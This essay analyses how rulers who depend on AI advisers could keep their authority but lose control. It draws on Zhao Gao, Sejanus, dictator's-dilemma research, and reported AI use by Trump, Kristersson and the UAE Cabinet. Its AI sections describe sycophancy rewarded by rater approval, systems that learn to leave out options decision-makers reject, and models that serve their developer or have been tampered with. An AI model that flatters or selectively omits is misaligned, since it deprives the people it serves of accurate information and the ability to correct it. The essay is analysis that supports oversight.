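# How rulers who depend on AI for information and judgment can lose control while keeping their authority

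## How a ruler can keep authority and lose control

A president, king or party leader can read only a small part of what his government knows. Aides, ministries and intelligence services choose that part for him, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do some of the choosing. Whoever chooses can shape a decision without having any right to make it. The ruler still signs, appoints and commands, but his orders may stop getting him what he wants. This problem is much older than computers, and two ancient courts show roughly how it works among people.

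### Zhao Gao and the deer

Zhao Gao, who served the first emperor of China's Qin dynasty, taught law to the emperor's youngest son and in 210 BC helped put him on the throne as the Second Emperor. Zhao was chancellor by 208 BC. According to Sima Qian's *Shiji*, a history compiled about a century later, Zhao wanted to revolt in 207 BC but was unsure whether the court officials would obey him, so he brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked, "Is the Chancellor mistaken?" When he turned to the officials around him, some kept quiet, some said it was a horse to please Zhao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later prosecuted those who had said deer, and from then on every official was afraid of him. Within weeks he forced the emperor to kill himself.

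The emperor could see that the animal was a deer, so Zhao's claim that it was a horse was unlikely to deceive him. In *The Chancellor Trap*, which uses Chinese chancellors as a model for AI in government, Niu (2026) reads the scene as a public test of loyalty. Each official learned how dangerous it was to contradict Zhao, and that his colleagues knew it too. Being right about the deer didn't help the emperor, because he would have to rely on the same frightened officials for facts he couldn't check himself, such as the movements of a rebel army three provinces away.

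The story illustrates the mechanism clearly, but it is weak evidence that events happened that way. Sima wrote about a century after the event, and a bamboo manuscript now at Peking University, the *Zhaozhengshu* or *Book of Zhao Zheng*, gives a different account of major events around the fall of the Qin. Huang (2024), in *A Further Examination of the Nature and Source of the Zhaozhengshu*, finds the manuscript disjointed, more concerned with moral instruction than with recording events, and written by someone who did not know how the Qin court issued its edicts. He concludes that it is too weak to overturn Sima's account. Yang (2024), in *A new textual study of the Han Bamboo Manuscript*, notes that scholars still disagree about what kind of text it is, and reads it as a veiled comment on a later succession dispute under the first Han emperor. The manuscript's flaws do not confirm the deer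 story, however, which is so neat that it may well have been embellished over a century of retelling.

### Sejanus and Tiberius

Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the only significant military force in Italy, under the emperor Tiberius, who ruled from AD 14 to 37. In *The Annals*, written around AD 109, Tacitus lists the advantages Sejanus saw in getting the emperor to leave Rome. Sejanus would control who saw Tiberius, and most of the letters would go through him because soldiers carried them. Tiberius, ageing and softened by retirement, would hand him more and more business. Without crowds of callers at his door, Sejanus would also attract less envy while his real power grew.

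So he began to complain to Tiberius about the bustle of the capital and to praise the quiet life. A trial in the senate happened to help him. A witness insisted on repeating, word for word, the insults that people used about Tiberius behind his back, which Tacitus says were often true. The emperor decided to avoid meetings where he would have to hear such things. He left Rome in 26 and settled on the island of Capri the following year.

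Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History, 58* that Sejanus had won over Tiberius's companions so completely that they reported to him everything the emperor said or did, "whereas no one informed Tiberius of what Sejanus did." In Dio's account, Sejanus seemed to be the emperor and Tiberius "a kind of island potentate". Champlin (2012), in *Seianus Augustus*, points out that Sejanus held no official power until the last year of his life. He ran the emperor's headquarters as a private agent, and his power came from being close to Tiberius and controlling who else got close.

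When Tiberius discovered the situation, he could not move openly against Sejanus, who had the Guard and much of the senate on his side. He went on honouring Sejanus, sent Rome contradictory letters about his own health, and secretly appointed Macro as the new commander of the Guard. On 18 October 31, Macro delivered the senate a long, rambling letter from Tiberius. Sejanus, who had come expecting a promotion, sat through a series of small complaints that each seemed harmless. In the closing lines, Tiberius asked the senators to put him under guard, and Sejanus was dead by the end of the day.

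The fifth book of Tacitus, which covered Sejanus's fall, survives only as a fragment, and Dio wrote nearly two centuries after the events. Champlin believes that Dio's account of the last day goes back to an eyewitness, but he calls the ancient narratives overall "thoroughly distorted by the outcome" and sees no good evidence that Sejanus ever plotted against Tiberius. Tacitus's list of motives must be partly guesswork, because nobody could have recorded what Sejanus privately foresaw. It is more certain that Tiberius stayed away from Rome and that Sejanus, whom he trusted, was his main link to the capital.

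### Authority, control and capture

Tiberius always kept his formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but for some years he lost much of his effective control, the power to make outcomes follow one's aims. Economists have built a formal model of this separation, and they call a concept similar to effective control "real authority".

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In its account, achieving goals takes a working loop of three functions: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. On Capri, Tiberius still made decisions and Rome carried them out, but his sensing had failed because nearly everything he learned about Sejanus came from Sejanus's friends. He could recover abruptly because, once the news reached him, he still had the authority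 to act on it and needed only a few men who would obey him ahead of Sejanus. The Second Emperor could see that the animal was a deer but, in Sima's account, had no one like Macro to act for him.

Political scientists and economists describe such relationships in terms of a principal and an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. Here the ruler is the principal and the adviser is the agent. There is nearly always an information asymmetry between them, meaning that the agent knows things the principal does not know and cannot easily check. Some asymmetry is necessary, since an adviser who knew only what the ruler already knew would be useless. It becomes a problem when the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal knows too little to notice.

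An agent in that position can lie, but often doesn't need to. It can mislead through framing, which means choosing which facts, comparisons and options to present and how to word them. Everything Sejanus said about the noise and crowds of Rome may have been accurate, but he contrasted them with the pleasures of solitude and left out how solitude would affect the emperor's correspondence.

Epistemic capture ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") occurs when an adviser has shaped a ruler's beliefs and options so much that the ruler's decisions serve the adviser's goals, though the ruler still formally makes them. Several more ordinary situations look like capture from outside but are not.

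A ruler can lose control of events through honest error. An adviser who believes a false report and passes it on will mislead the ruler, perhaps disastrously, but no one gains control in the ruler's place. Chin and colleagues similarly point out that humans can lose control through the disruption an AI system causes, without the system gaining any. Honest mistakes also tend to help the adviser in some cases and hurt him in others, whereas a captured ruler's mistakes tend to favor whoever has captured him.

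Every good adviser influences the ruler. A ruler can usually take the adviser's side and still be in control if he has independent channels, which are sources of information that don't pass through the adviser he uses them to check. They let him find out when he shouldn't take the adviser's side. Before he left Rome, Tiberius listened to Sejanus constantly, but he also sat in the senate and heard petitions, and until AD 23 he had a grown son, Drusus, who openly hated Sejanus. When Sejanus asked in AD 25 to marry Drusus's widow, Tiberius, in Tacitus's account, replied with warm compliments and a string of objections, and granted nothing.

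Of these cases, a single successful lie is the hardest to tell from capture, because it can do as much damage. Tacitus repeats a rumour that Sejanus told Tiberius his son Drusus meant to poison him, and warned him to refuse the first cup at dinner in Drusus's house. In the rumour, Tiberius took the cup and passed it to Drusus, who suspected nothing, drank it and died. Tacitus rejects the story because no good writer vouches for it, and because no man of experience would kill his only son without hearing him first, when he could have interrogated the slave who brought the poison. Even if the rumour were true, it would describe one false belief and one terrible decision by an emperor who still had his other sources. A single lie is usually weak for the reason Tacitus raises, that the victim can ask someone else. Capture is worse because by then the ruler has hardly anyone else to ask, or no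 longer thinks to ask.

### A working test

In most cases, a ruler has lost control of a decision if he would have decided differently, given his own aims, had he seen the evidence his adviser held. That evidence includes the options the adviser considered and dropped, because a ruler can choose sensibly from a bad list and still go wrong.

One test for capture is whether the ruler would have decided differently if he had known what his advisers knew. For the honours that Tiberius heaped on Sejanus in the late 20s AD, the answer appears to be yes, because he began preparing to destroy Sejanus once he learned what his companions had kept from him. The answer is normally no when the adviser made an honest error, because he had no better information to give, and it is usually no when the ruler can check the adviser's influence. A single lie produces only one yes, so the test works best on a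 run of decisions. Capture is the likely explanation when the answer is repeatedly yes and the difference keeps favouring the adviser. A careless adviser who leaves out important information will also produce some yeses, but they won't consistently favour one side.

The words "by his own aims" mean that control doesn't depend on whether a decision is wise or decent. A fully informed ruler who orders a massacre is still in control, however cruel he is. If an adviser steers a kind ruler into good works, that ruler may have lost a great deal of control.

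The test is much harder to apply to the move to Capri. Tacitus follows most historians in attributing it to Sejanus, but then doubts this explanation because Tiberius lived in the same isolation for six years after Sejanus died. He considers whether Tiberius had wanted to go all along, to hide his cruelty and lust, because age had made him ashamed of his looks, or to get away from his mother. If Tiberius knew by 31 what Sejanus had been doing and still stayed away, then showing him the evidence in 26 would presumably not have kept him in Rome, and the move fails the test.

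But Tiberius faced a different choice in 31 than in 26. With Sejanus gone, Tiberius no longer gave him power by staying away, so the best reason to return had disappeared. Five years away from Rome may also have changed what Tiberius wanted, and the test depends on his aims in 26. The only record of those aims comes from a historian weighing rumours some eighty years later. On balance, the departure looks like the emperor's own wish, which Sejanus encouraged. What Sejanus later did with the emperor's absence is a stronger candidate for capture. One relationship can contain both, so the question of capture has to be asked about particular decisions rather than about the adviser in general.

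### When the adviser is an AI system

An AI adviser is an AI system that gathers, selects, summarises or judges information for a ruler or his staff, or proposes options to them. The ruler does not have to use it himself. If an official asks the system which of four hundred cables matter, its selection shapes the ruler's briefing before anyone starts writing it.

Most such systems today rest on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives in a plausible way. Developers then train it further so that it answers questions, condenses documents and drafts memos. In one common method people rate its answers, and the training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that earns high ratings. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as search engines, databases, email or other software, which lets it carry out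 a task of many steps with little supervision. (This is a different use of "agent" from the economists', though an AI agent that works for a ruler is an agent in both senses.)

Engineers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. A "goal" here is whatever outcome the system's behaviour reliably tends to bring about, so calling a system misaligned does not imply malice or any inner life. A familiar example is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear, which Niu traces to the training just described. If raters like confident answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement, whether or not the answer is true. A leader who asks why an offensive will succeed may then get a fluent list of reasons and little about why it might fail.

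Capture does not require a scheme, although historians say that Zhao Gao and Sejanus schemed. The working test depends on the evidence, the decision and the ruler's aims, so its result is the same whether or not the adviser has anything resembling an intention. Suppose a ministry tunes its drafting system on how often the minister accepts the first draft. The system could learn to leave out the kinds of option that ministers tend to send back, and the head of government might have picked one of those. The decision would then have gone the way the system's training favoured, even though nobody planned it.

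An AI system that steers a ruler's decisions may be pursuing goals that emerged in training without anyone noticing. It may also be serving its developer, which may be a company or a foreign state with its own interest in what the ruler decides, or an intruder who has tampered with the model or the documents it reads. In each case, the ruler can receive the same well-written memo. A system that serves its developer may not even be malfunctioning. It can do exactly what it was built to do, pass every test the developer set, and still lead the ruler to sign orders that serve the developer's interests.

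## Why rulers are badly informed and what AI changes

A ruler can be badly informed without anyone like Sejanus or Zhao Gao at court. Ordinary subordinates with no plan to control him still hide bad news to protect their careers. Political scientists describe a dictator's information problem, in which subordinates tell a ruler less of the truth the more people fear him. An AI adviser has no career to protect, but whether it would solve this problem depends on why people hide things from rulers.

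### Fear and false praise

The economist Ronald Wintrobe analyzed this problem in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). When a ruler jails his critics, people keep their complaints to themselves. If only contented people cheered, he could still learn something from who stayed silent. But silence soon looks like disloyalty, so discontented people cheer too, and the ruler can't tell from the cheering whether people support him. *The economics of dictatorship*, an essay on the book, quotes Wintrobe's remark that subjects want a dictator to believe he is loved, because only then are they safe.

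In the chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing and often entered musical contests during his reign. He couldn't learn from any judge's verdict how well he played. In a later summary of his theory, Wintrobe (2001) starts from the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has. Repression alone won't keep such a ruler in office, so he also buys loyalty, which gives people one more reason to fake it.

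*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of this. In a very repressive regime, the ruler risks either sending out his security forces when there is no threat or holding them back when there is one. In the model, the opposition is also unsure how popular he is, and people who hate him won't rebel if they think they are alone. A ruler may therefore know very little about his country and still hold office for decades, with his authority intact but much less effective control than he thinks.

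### Telling the boss what he already thinks

Subordinates can mislead a boss even if they don't fear him. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) showed that an ordinary reward for hard work can be enough to make them do it. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post on the paper, sets out the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number and has a rough estimate of his own. An employee can work to get another estimate, which is more accurate the harder he works. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close his report comes to the boss's own estimate.

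This reward does get people to work. An employee who works hard will usually report something closer to the truth than one who guesses, and therefore closer to B. But an employee who knows roughly what the boss thinks can get even closer to B by shading his report towards it.

Suppose an analyst estimates that the enemy has 40,000 troops, and the ruler believes it has 20,000. The analyst splits the difference and reports 30,000. The ruler, who thinks this is an independent estimate and trusts it as much as his own, averages the two and settles on 25,000. If he had heard the analyst's real estimate, he would have settled on 30,000. He has unknowingly counted his own opinion twice, and he may also feel reassured that the analyst's number was so close to his.

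Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up such incentives and accept lazier employees who tell the truth. He also found that the urge to conform tends to centralise decisions, since bosses have less reason to delegate to people who echo them. A boss could avoid the problem by hiding his opinion, but that is difficult for a ruler whose opinions are widely reported.

### Why insecure rulers avoid able advisers

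Rulers often don't hire people who are very good at finding things out, even though such people could keep them better informed. "Dictators and Their Viziers", by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains that a vizier (a Muslim ruler's chief minister) can use the same judgement that makes him useful to work out when he would gain from betraying the ruler. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

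For example, suppose half of all plots against the ruler are strong and succeed nine times in ten, while the other half are weak and succeed one time in ten. A vizier who joins a successful plot gains 10, one who joins a failed plot loses 20, and one who stays out gets nothing. A dull vizier can't tell strong plots from weak ones, so he sees an even chance of success. He would lose 5 on average by joining, so he always stays loyal. An able vizier can tell them apart. He would lose 17 on average by joining a weak plot and gain 7 by joining a strong one, so he betrays the ruler exactly when the plot is likely to succeed.

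A secure ruler seldom faces a serious plot and benefits from an able vizier every day, so he can risk employing one. A ruler with many enemies is more likely to pick someone dull. The rulers who most need good analysis therefore tend to employ the people least able to provide it. In a 2013 column for The Moscow Times, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the paper's two authors called this a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

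*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, presents a theory in which the problem reinforces itself. Repression makes the ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose later. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence, which makes a bad decision more likely. A ruler can end up in an information bubble this way even if every choice he makes is rational.

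### Which of these conditions apply to an AI adviser

An AI system loses nothing by reporting a lost battle to an angry ruler, but the officials around it might suffer for it. One official chooses which cables the system reads, another words the question, and a third decides whether to take the answer to the ruler. If the answer is dangerous to deliver, any of them can reword the question until the system gives a safer answer.

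Prendergast's argument applies well to machines because it requires only that someone reward answers for matching what they already believe, not that the adviser be afraid or ambitious. Developers who train a model on people's ratings do this whenever the raters can't check the answer, and this is one source of sycophancy. A model can often guess what the asker believes from the wording of the question, as with "How soon will the sanctions break them?", which implies that the sanctions will work. The argument is weaker when the truth eventually comes out, because developers can then score the answer against it, as they can with a forecast of next month's grain price. It is also weaker if the ruler's own approval plays no part in the training, which is the nearest equivalent to Prendergast's flat wage.

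The vizier model could apply to AI advisers even though a language model can't be bribed with territory. It assumes only that the adviser gains from something the ruler would not want and can tell when to pursue it. A misaligned system might meet both conditions, as might one that serves its developer, and greater ability would make either more dangerous.

The ruler's own behaviour is likely to change more. An insecure ruler who would never appoint a brilliant general for fear of creating a rival may not see software as a threat. He will probably want the most capable system he can get, especially if his enemies have one. Choosing a mediocre vizier meant worse advice, but it helped protect him. With AI, he may give up that protection just when his adviser is most capable.

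### How much distortion researchers have measured

Concealment is hard to measure because people who do it well leave little trace. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares countries' reported economic growth with satellite records of their brightness at night. Night-time light tends to rise with economic activity, and officials can hardly manipulate it, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. Martinez measured how much reported GDP rises when a country's light grows by one percent. If every government reported honestly, this ratio should not depend on the political system once other differences between countries are accounted for. He found that it is larger in autocracies and estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 3 percent would report about 4 percent.

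*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), an earlier version of Martinez's paper, tested whether there were innocent reasons for autocracies to report more output per unit of light. Economic structure, the quality of statistical offices, urbanisation and electrification did not explain the gap. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. We would expect this pattern if governments manipulated the figures, and it is harder to explain by differences in street lighting.

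But these are published figures, and a government can deceive the public while its ruler sees accurate ones. The Becker Friedman Institute mentions two cases that suggest rulers often lack accurate figures too. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, allegedly admitted that the country's official GDP estimates were unreliable. The Soviet government executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked their findings, which gave whoever ran the next census a strong reason to report results the government would like.

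In *Concealing Corruption*, Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen (2018) measured distortion inside a government by analysing leaked emails from the propaganda department of a prefecture, the level of government below a province, in south central China. They call it J. Prefecture. The department's jobs included monitoring online complaints and reporting them to the province. Among 2,768 emails from 2012 to 2014, the researchers found 643 monitoring reports. Some went to the province and others stayed inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could see what the province never received.

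Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them, or 42 percent, to the province. It was less likely to pass on complaints that accused the prefecture's government of embezzlement, graft or violence than complaints about issues like pollution or schools. It also tended to hide wrongdoing in counties whose officials had worked with the prefecture's leaders or came from the same place, and was more likely to report it in other counties. The department described public feeling as positive in almost every report. It described it as negative in only 20, and softened the description each time.

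The propaganda department dropped more complaints about corruption when the accused had friends in the prefecture's leadership. Those leaders decided whether the department's head got promoted, and the provincial propaganda department did not. This explains the pattern better than the more innocent reasons Pan and Chen considered, such as that officials thought the complaints were hearsay or too minor to pass on (Stanford News, 2018). Those reasons might explain why the department dropped a complaint, but not why it dropped more of them when the accused had such friends.

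The department mostly left things out and rarely invented anything. Pan and Chen think omission is safer for officials because they can still say they reported public opinion regularly. It is also harder for a superior to catch, since everything he checks turns out to be true.

The study covers only one prefecture, and the researchers couldn't observe phone calls or conversations. The province may have learned some of the missing facts in other ways, though the department would then have taken a risk for little benefit. J. Prefecture does not look unusual, since 45 of the 54 prefectures that Pan and Chen sampled at random had the same arrangement of career incentives between prefecture and province.

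China's Great Leap Forward shows how much damage inflated reports can do. In 1958 local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the state took grain from the villages as if those harvests were real. Many millions of people died in the famine that followed. Pan and Chen cite a 2011 study by Kung and Chen, which found that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain purchase figures, and that the falsification led to higher death rates.

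Bad reports were only part of the cause. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong about the exaggerated figures, and Mao dismissed him. An AI adviser could have sent the same warning without fear of dismissal. But Mao could still have ignored it, and the officials who ran the system might have been afraid to let it send such warnings after seeing what happened to Peng.

### The case for a machine that has nothing to fear

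Most of the complaints that J. Prefecture kept from the province stayed online, on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. The province relied on the prefecture's summaries because reading everything takes so long. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that it would take 2,080 hours, about a year of full-time work, to identify three years of strikes from related posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. A language model could read the same posts in far less time. A county official's birthplace would not affect what it reported, and the prefecture's leaders could not influence it by offering a promotion.

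There is some evidence that this kind of reading can inform a government. Pan and Chen also cite research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, who found that Weibo posts mentioning officials' names and corruption predicted which officials the central government would later charge. Martinez's work suggests that satellites can help too. A ruler who distrusts a governor's growth figures can check them against night-time light, and one who suspects that a granary is empty may be able to count the trucks going in and out.

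The historian Yuval Harari took this argument further in 2018. He thought twentieth-century dictatorships were handicapped by trying to gather all information in one place, where nobody could process it, but that machine learning might turn this into a "decisive advantage".

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 with *Spirals of Delusion*. They argued that officials manipulate any data that affects their careers and that an algorithm can't repair the data they feed it, as Farrell (2023) summarises in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. They also expected AI's own biases to do more harm under authoritarian rule. For instance, a system that learns from arrest records may send more police to the districts where they already make most arrests, and the new arrests then seem to confirm its predictions.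 Residents and journalists have some chance of exposing this loop in an open society, but it may run for years in a dictatorship. Farrell concedes that these were "plausibility claims" rather than tested findings.

### Learning from people who censor themselves

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested a related idea. He argues that repression spoils the data AI learns from, a problem he originally called the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). When people expect punishment for what they write, they avoid certain subjects or pretend to hold safe opinions. A model trained on their posts then has few examples of what angry people say when they are honest.

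In a test Farrell describes, Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. He then ran simulations to see how such a model could be improved. More posts from Weibo, which is censored, hardly helped, even in large amounts. The model became significantly more accurate when he added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, because it could learn from the kind of language that Weibo users avoided.

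The test used a censorship system that finds posts to delete, but the same gap would affect an AI adviser that had to judge public anger from those posts. The gap would matter most in a crisis, when people suddenly start to write things that were rare in the model's training data. The result is much less relevant to questions that don't depend on what frightened people write, such as the size of a foreign army.

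Yang was still defending the argument in 2025, when he presented *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* at a conference. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, he writes that better algorithms, more computing power or more data won't solve the problem, though in his own Twitter result, data from the right source did help. Many language models now learn from text from all over the world, including a great deal of uncensored writing, so the problem is probably smaller for them than for a model trained only on Weibo.

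Foreign text can also mislead a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that people inside China often discuss politics in a very different style from people on Western platforms, so a model trained on one may misread the other. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a co-author warn that censorship and propaganda in authoritarian countries can affect the output of AI developed in democracies. A democratic leader's AI adviser may therefore have been trained partly on text that a foreign government shaped.

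*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, cites China's abrupt change of Covid policy as evidence that surveillance does not solve the problem. After protests in late 2022, Beijing announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters. The article concludes that AI trained on the behavior of a fearful population learns from signals that are "evasive, censored, and strategically manipulated". The episode is weak evidence for this, because the economy was under heavy strain and the government might have changed course even if it had understood public opinion perfectly.

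Secret surveillance may also get around some of the self-censorship Yang describes. People who praise the government in public may complain in private messages, and their purchases and travel can reveal things they would not post. They can learn to hide this evidence too, but that takes more effort than leaving a sentence out of a post.

Better training data would not make officials' reports honest either. A language model learns general patterns in training, but it has to get current facts, such as how much grain is in a provincial granary, from the documents it is given. If the governor has lied in those documents, even a perfectly trained model may repeat the lie. It can detect the lie only if it has other evidence to compare with the documents, such as satellite images or railway records.

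AI is therefore most likely to help a ruler learn facts that leave traces his subordinates can't control. Most of the online complaints in J. Prefecture stayed on websites that the prefecture could not censor, so a province with a good language model could have collected them without asking the prefecture. The provincial leaders would still not have had time to read them. They would have asked the model to pick out the most important, and the choice of what to leave out would have passed from the propaganda department to the model.

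## Which leaders already take advice from AI

A handful of leaders have said they use AI, and a few governments have announced that it will help run their cabinets. The amount of work they give it varies widely. A prime minister who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has usually already heard one from a person, but a minister who reads an AI recommendation on every agenda item may not have. Most of the public evidence comes from leaders who like to appear modern or from anonymous officials.

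### Second opinions

The simplest use is looking something up. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, used Google's chatbot Gemini to check points of law, according to his office in The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. The same article mentions Tommy Tuberville, a US senator who on long drives asks ChatGPT about public health insurance. Anyone can check such answers against a statute or a government website, but people often ask a chatbot so that they don't have to read those sources.

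Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French chatbot, for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. After criticism in the Swedish press, his spokesman said Kristersson did not enter security-sensitive information.

Asking for the opposite view is sensible because it prompts even a sycophantic chatbot to raise objections. But the chatbot will argue as fluently against a good plan as against a bad one, so Kristersson still has to judge the objections himself. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could make him overconfident in it.

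Kristersson also gets information and advice from ministries, coalition partners and parliament. A chatbot that only adds to what they tell him is unlikely to cut him off from them. It would be less useful as a second opinion if his staff had consulted the same chatbot before giving him theirs.

### Trump's questions to Grok

In December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, came to the Oval Office for a secret meeting. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa 2026), a TIME article quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard 2026), reports that President Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok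 described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and said many Venezuelans would likely celebrate his downfall.

US special forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

This account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official, and nobody has published the conversation. The Korea Times reports that when reporters on Air Force One asked Trump how he uses AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

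No evidence shows that Grok's answer caused the operation. Amoussou's *Capture de Maduro* (2026) points out that Trump had confirmed by mid-October 2025 that he had authorised covert CIA operations in Venezuela. The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) describes months of planning, including a model of Maduro's safe house where soldiers could practise the raid. The raid came at most about a month after the meeting, so the planning must have started before the meeting. Mediafax's *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea împotriva lui Maduro* adds that Trump asked only how people might react, and that TIME does not report that Grok recommended capturing Maduro.

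Nothing in TIME's account suggests that Trump had doubts about ordering the raid or that Grok settled them. But a president can plan a raid and still have doubts about ordering it, so Grok's prediction could have mattered a little if it reassured him.

Some headlines claimed much more. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* says Trump spent the hours asking whether Venezuelans would celebrate, but in TIME's account he spent them on his presidency and legacy, and Venezuela came up along the way.

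Even if the answer changed nothing in Venezuela, it may affect how Trump uses Grok next. Maduro was widely known to be unpopular, so predicting that many Venezuelans would be glad to see him go took little skill. If Trump now thinks Grok is ingenious because it got an easy question right, he may trust it too much on a hard one. The question was also narrow. Crowds on the first day are weak evidence of who will govern afterwards, and The Daily Beast notes that Venezuelans had still not had a free election by October. Grok may have given Trump a warning about the aftermath that the official forgot or left out. Without the transcript, nobody outside the room can tell whether Grok answered badly or the official summarized a good answer badly.

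Musk's presence also matters because his companies have a great deal at stake in US government decisions. There is no evidence that he influenced what Grok told Trump, but Grok would be a poor independent check on what Musk says about any subject that touches those interests.

### Drafts and summaries

A leader can also receive AI's work without asking for it. In the US House of Representatives, a summary accompanying an amendment to a defence bill accidentally included text generated by Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The amendment's sponsor, Anna Paulina Luna, defended her staff's use of AI. The mistake caused no known harm, but colleagues would not have learned how her office wrote the summary if someone had deleted the stray text.

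The stakes are higher in the armed forces. Mediafax reports that, according to Pentagon officials, a government version of Grok helped deploy forces and select targets during the war with Iran. A president who sees a short list of strike options may not know which of them came from a language model, or which options the model left out.

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), openly uses AI summaries. Its Executive Council, chaired by Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed, first met with the help of an "AI Committee System" in September 2026. The system analysed proposals, wrote executive summaries and supplied information during the discussion, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). At the meeting, the crown prince approved the second five-year phase of a programme to improve the emirate's neighbourhoods, which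 has a total budget of 42 billion dirhams (about $11.4 billion). He also approved an expansion of state-backed nurseries from about 3,250 children to 12,000 places.

The National reports that everything the system produces is traceable to its source documents. This guards against fabrication, because a council member who doubts a figure can look it up, but it does much less to prevent omissions. The propaganda department in J. Prefecture could have given a source for every complaint it passed on and still hidden the rest. To catch an omission, someone on the council has to read the proposals as well as the summaries, even though the summaries are meant to save them that work.

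### The Cabinet AI Advisor in the United Arab Emirates

The federal government of the UAE has gone further in taking advice from AI than any other government whose plans are public. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017. On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced on X that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. The system would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse their decisions immediately, give technical advice and make their policies more efficient (post quoted in The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*).

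In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The change was more than a new sign on the door, because this council reviews policies, laws and strategies from federal bodies and makes recommendations on them to the Cabinet. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, chairs it. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* ties the change to a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "more autonomous execution and decision-making". (Agentic AI means AI agents.)

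On 2 September 2026, the UAE Cabinet launched its own system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which has 32 specialised AI advisers. According to the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they analyse the programmes, policies and laws that come before the Cabinet and assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each. They compare each subject with practice abroad and with national priorities, then make recommendations. They also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system will connect new topics with past Cabinet decisions and present final recommendations on each subject.

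If the system works as the government describes, ministers will seldom discuss anything the system hasn't analysed first. This could help considerably, because a minister of education can't judge the fiscal effects of a shipping law, and a system that has processed every past decision may detect that a proposal contradicts one.

The announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the risk. The government did not name the system's models or the company that built it. It published no test results and did not say how a minister could contest a recommendation or whether ministers also get an analysis written by people. It did mention confidentiality and cybersecurity as principles. Both protect the Cabinet's secrets, and cybersecurity also makes it harder for an intruder to tamper with the advice, but neither prevents the system itself from giving wrong or slanted advice.

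The government also did not explain how the 32 advisers relate to one another. Their agreement would be some evidence that they are right if they run on different models and reach their conclusions separately, but if they are one model with 32 sets of instructions, they may well make the same mistakes.

The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". Such a list can keep out planted documents and internet rumours, but it also gives whoever approves it a great deal of influence. A ministry whose reports are on the list can shape the advice on every related subject, and the advice may never mention a critic whose work isn't on it. The announcement does not identify who draws up the list.

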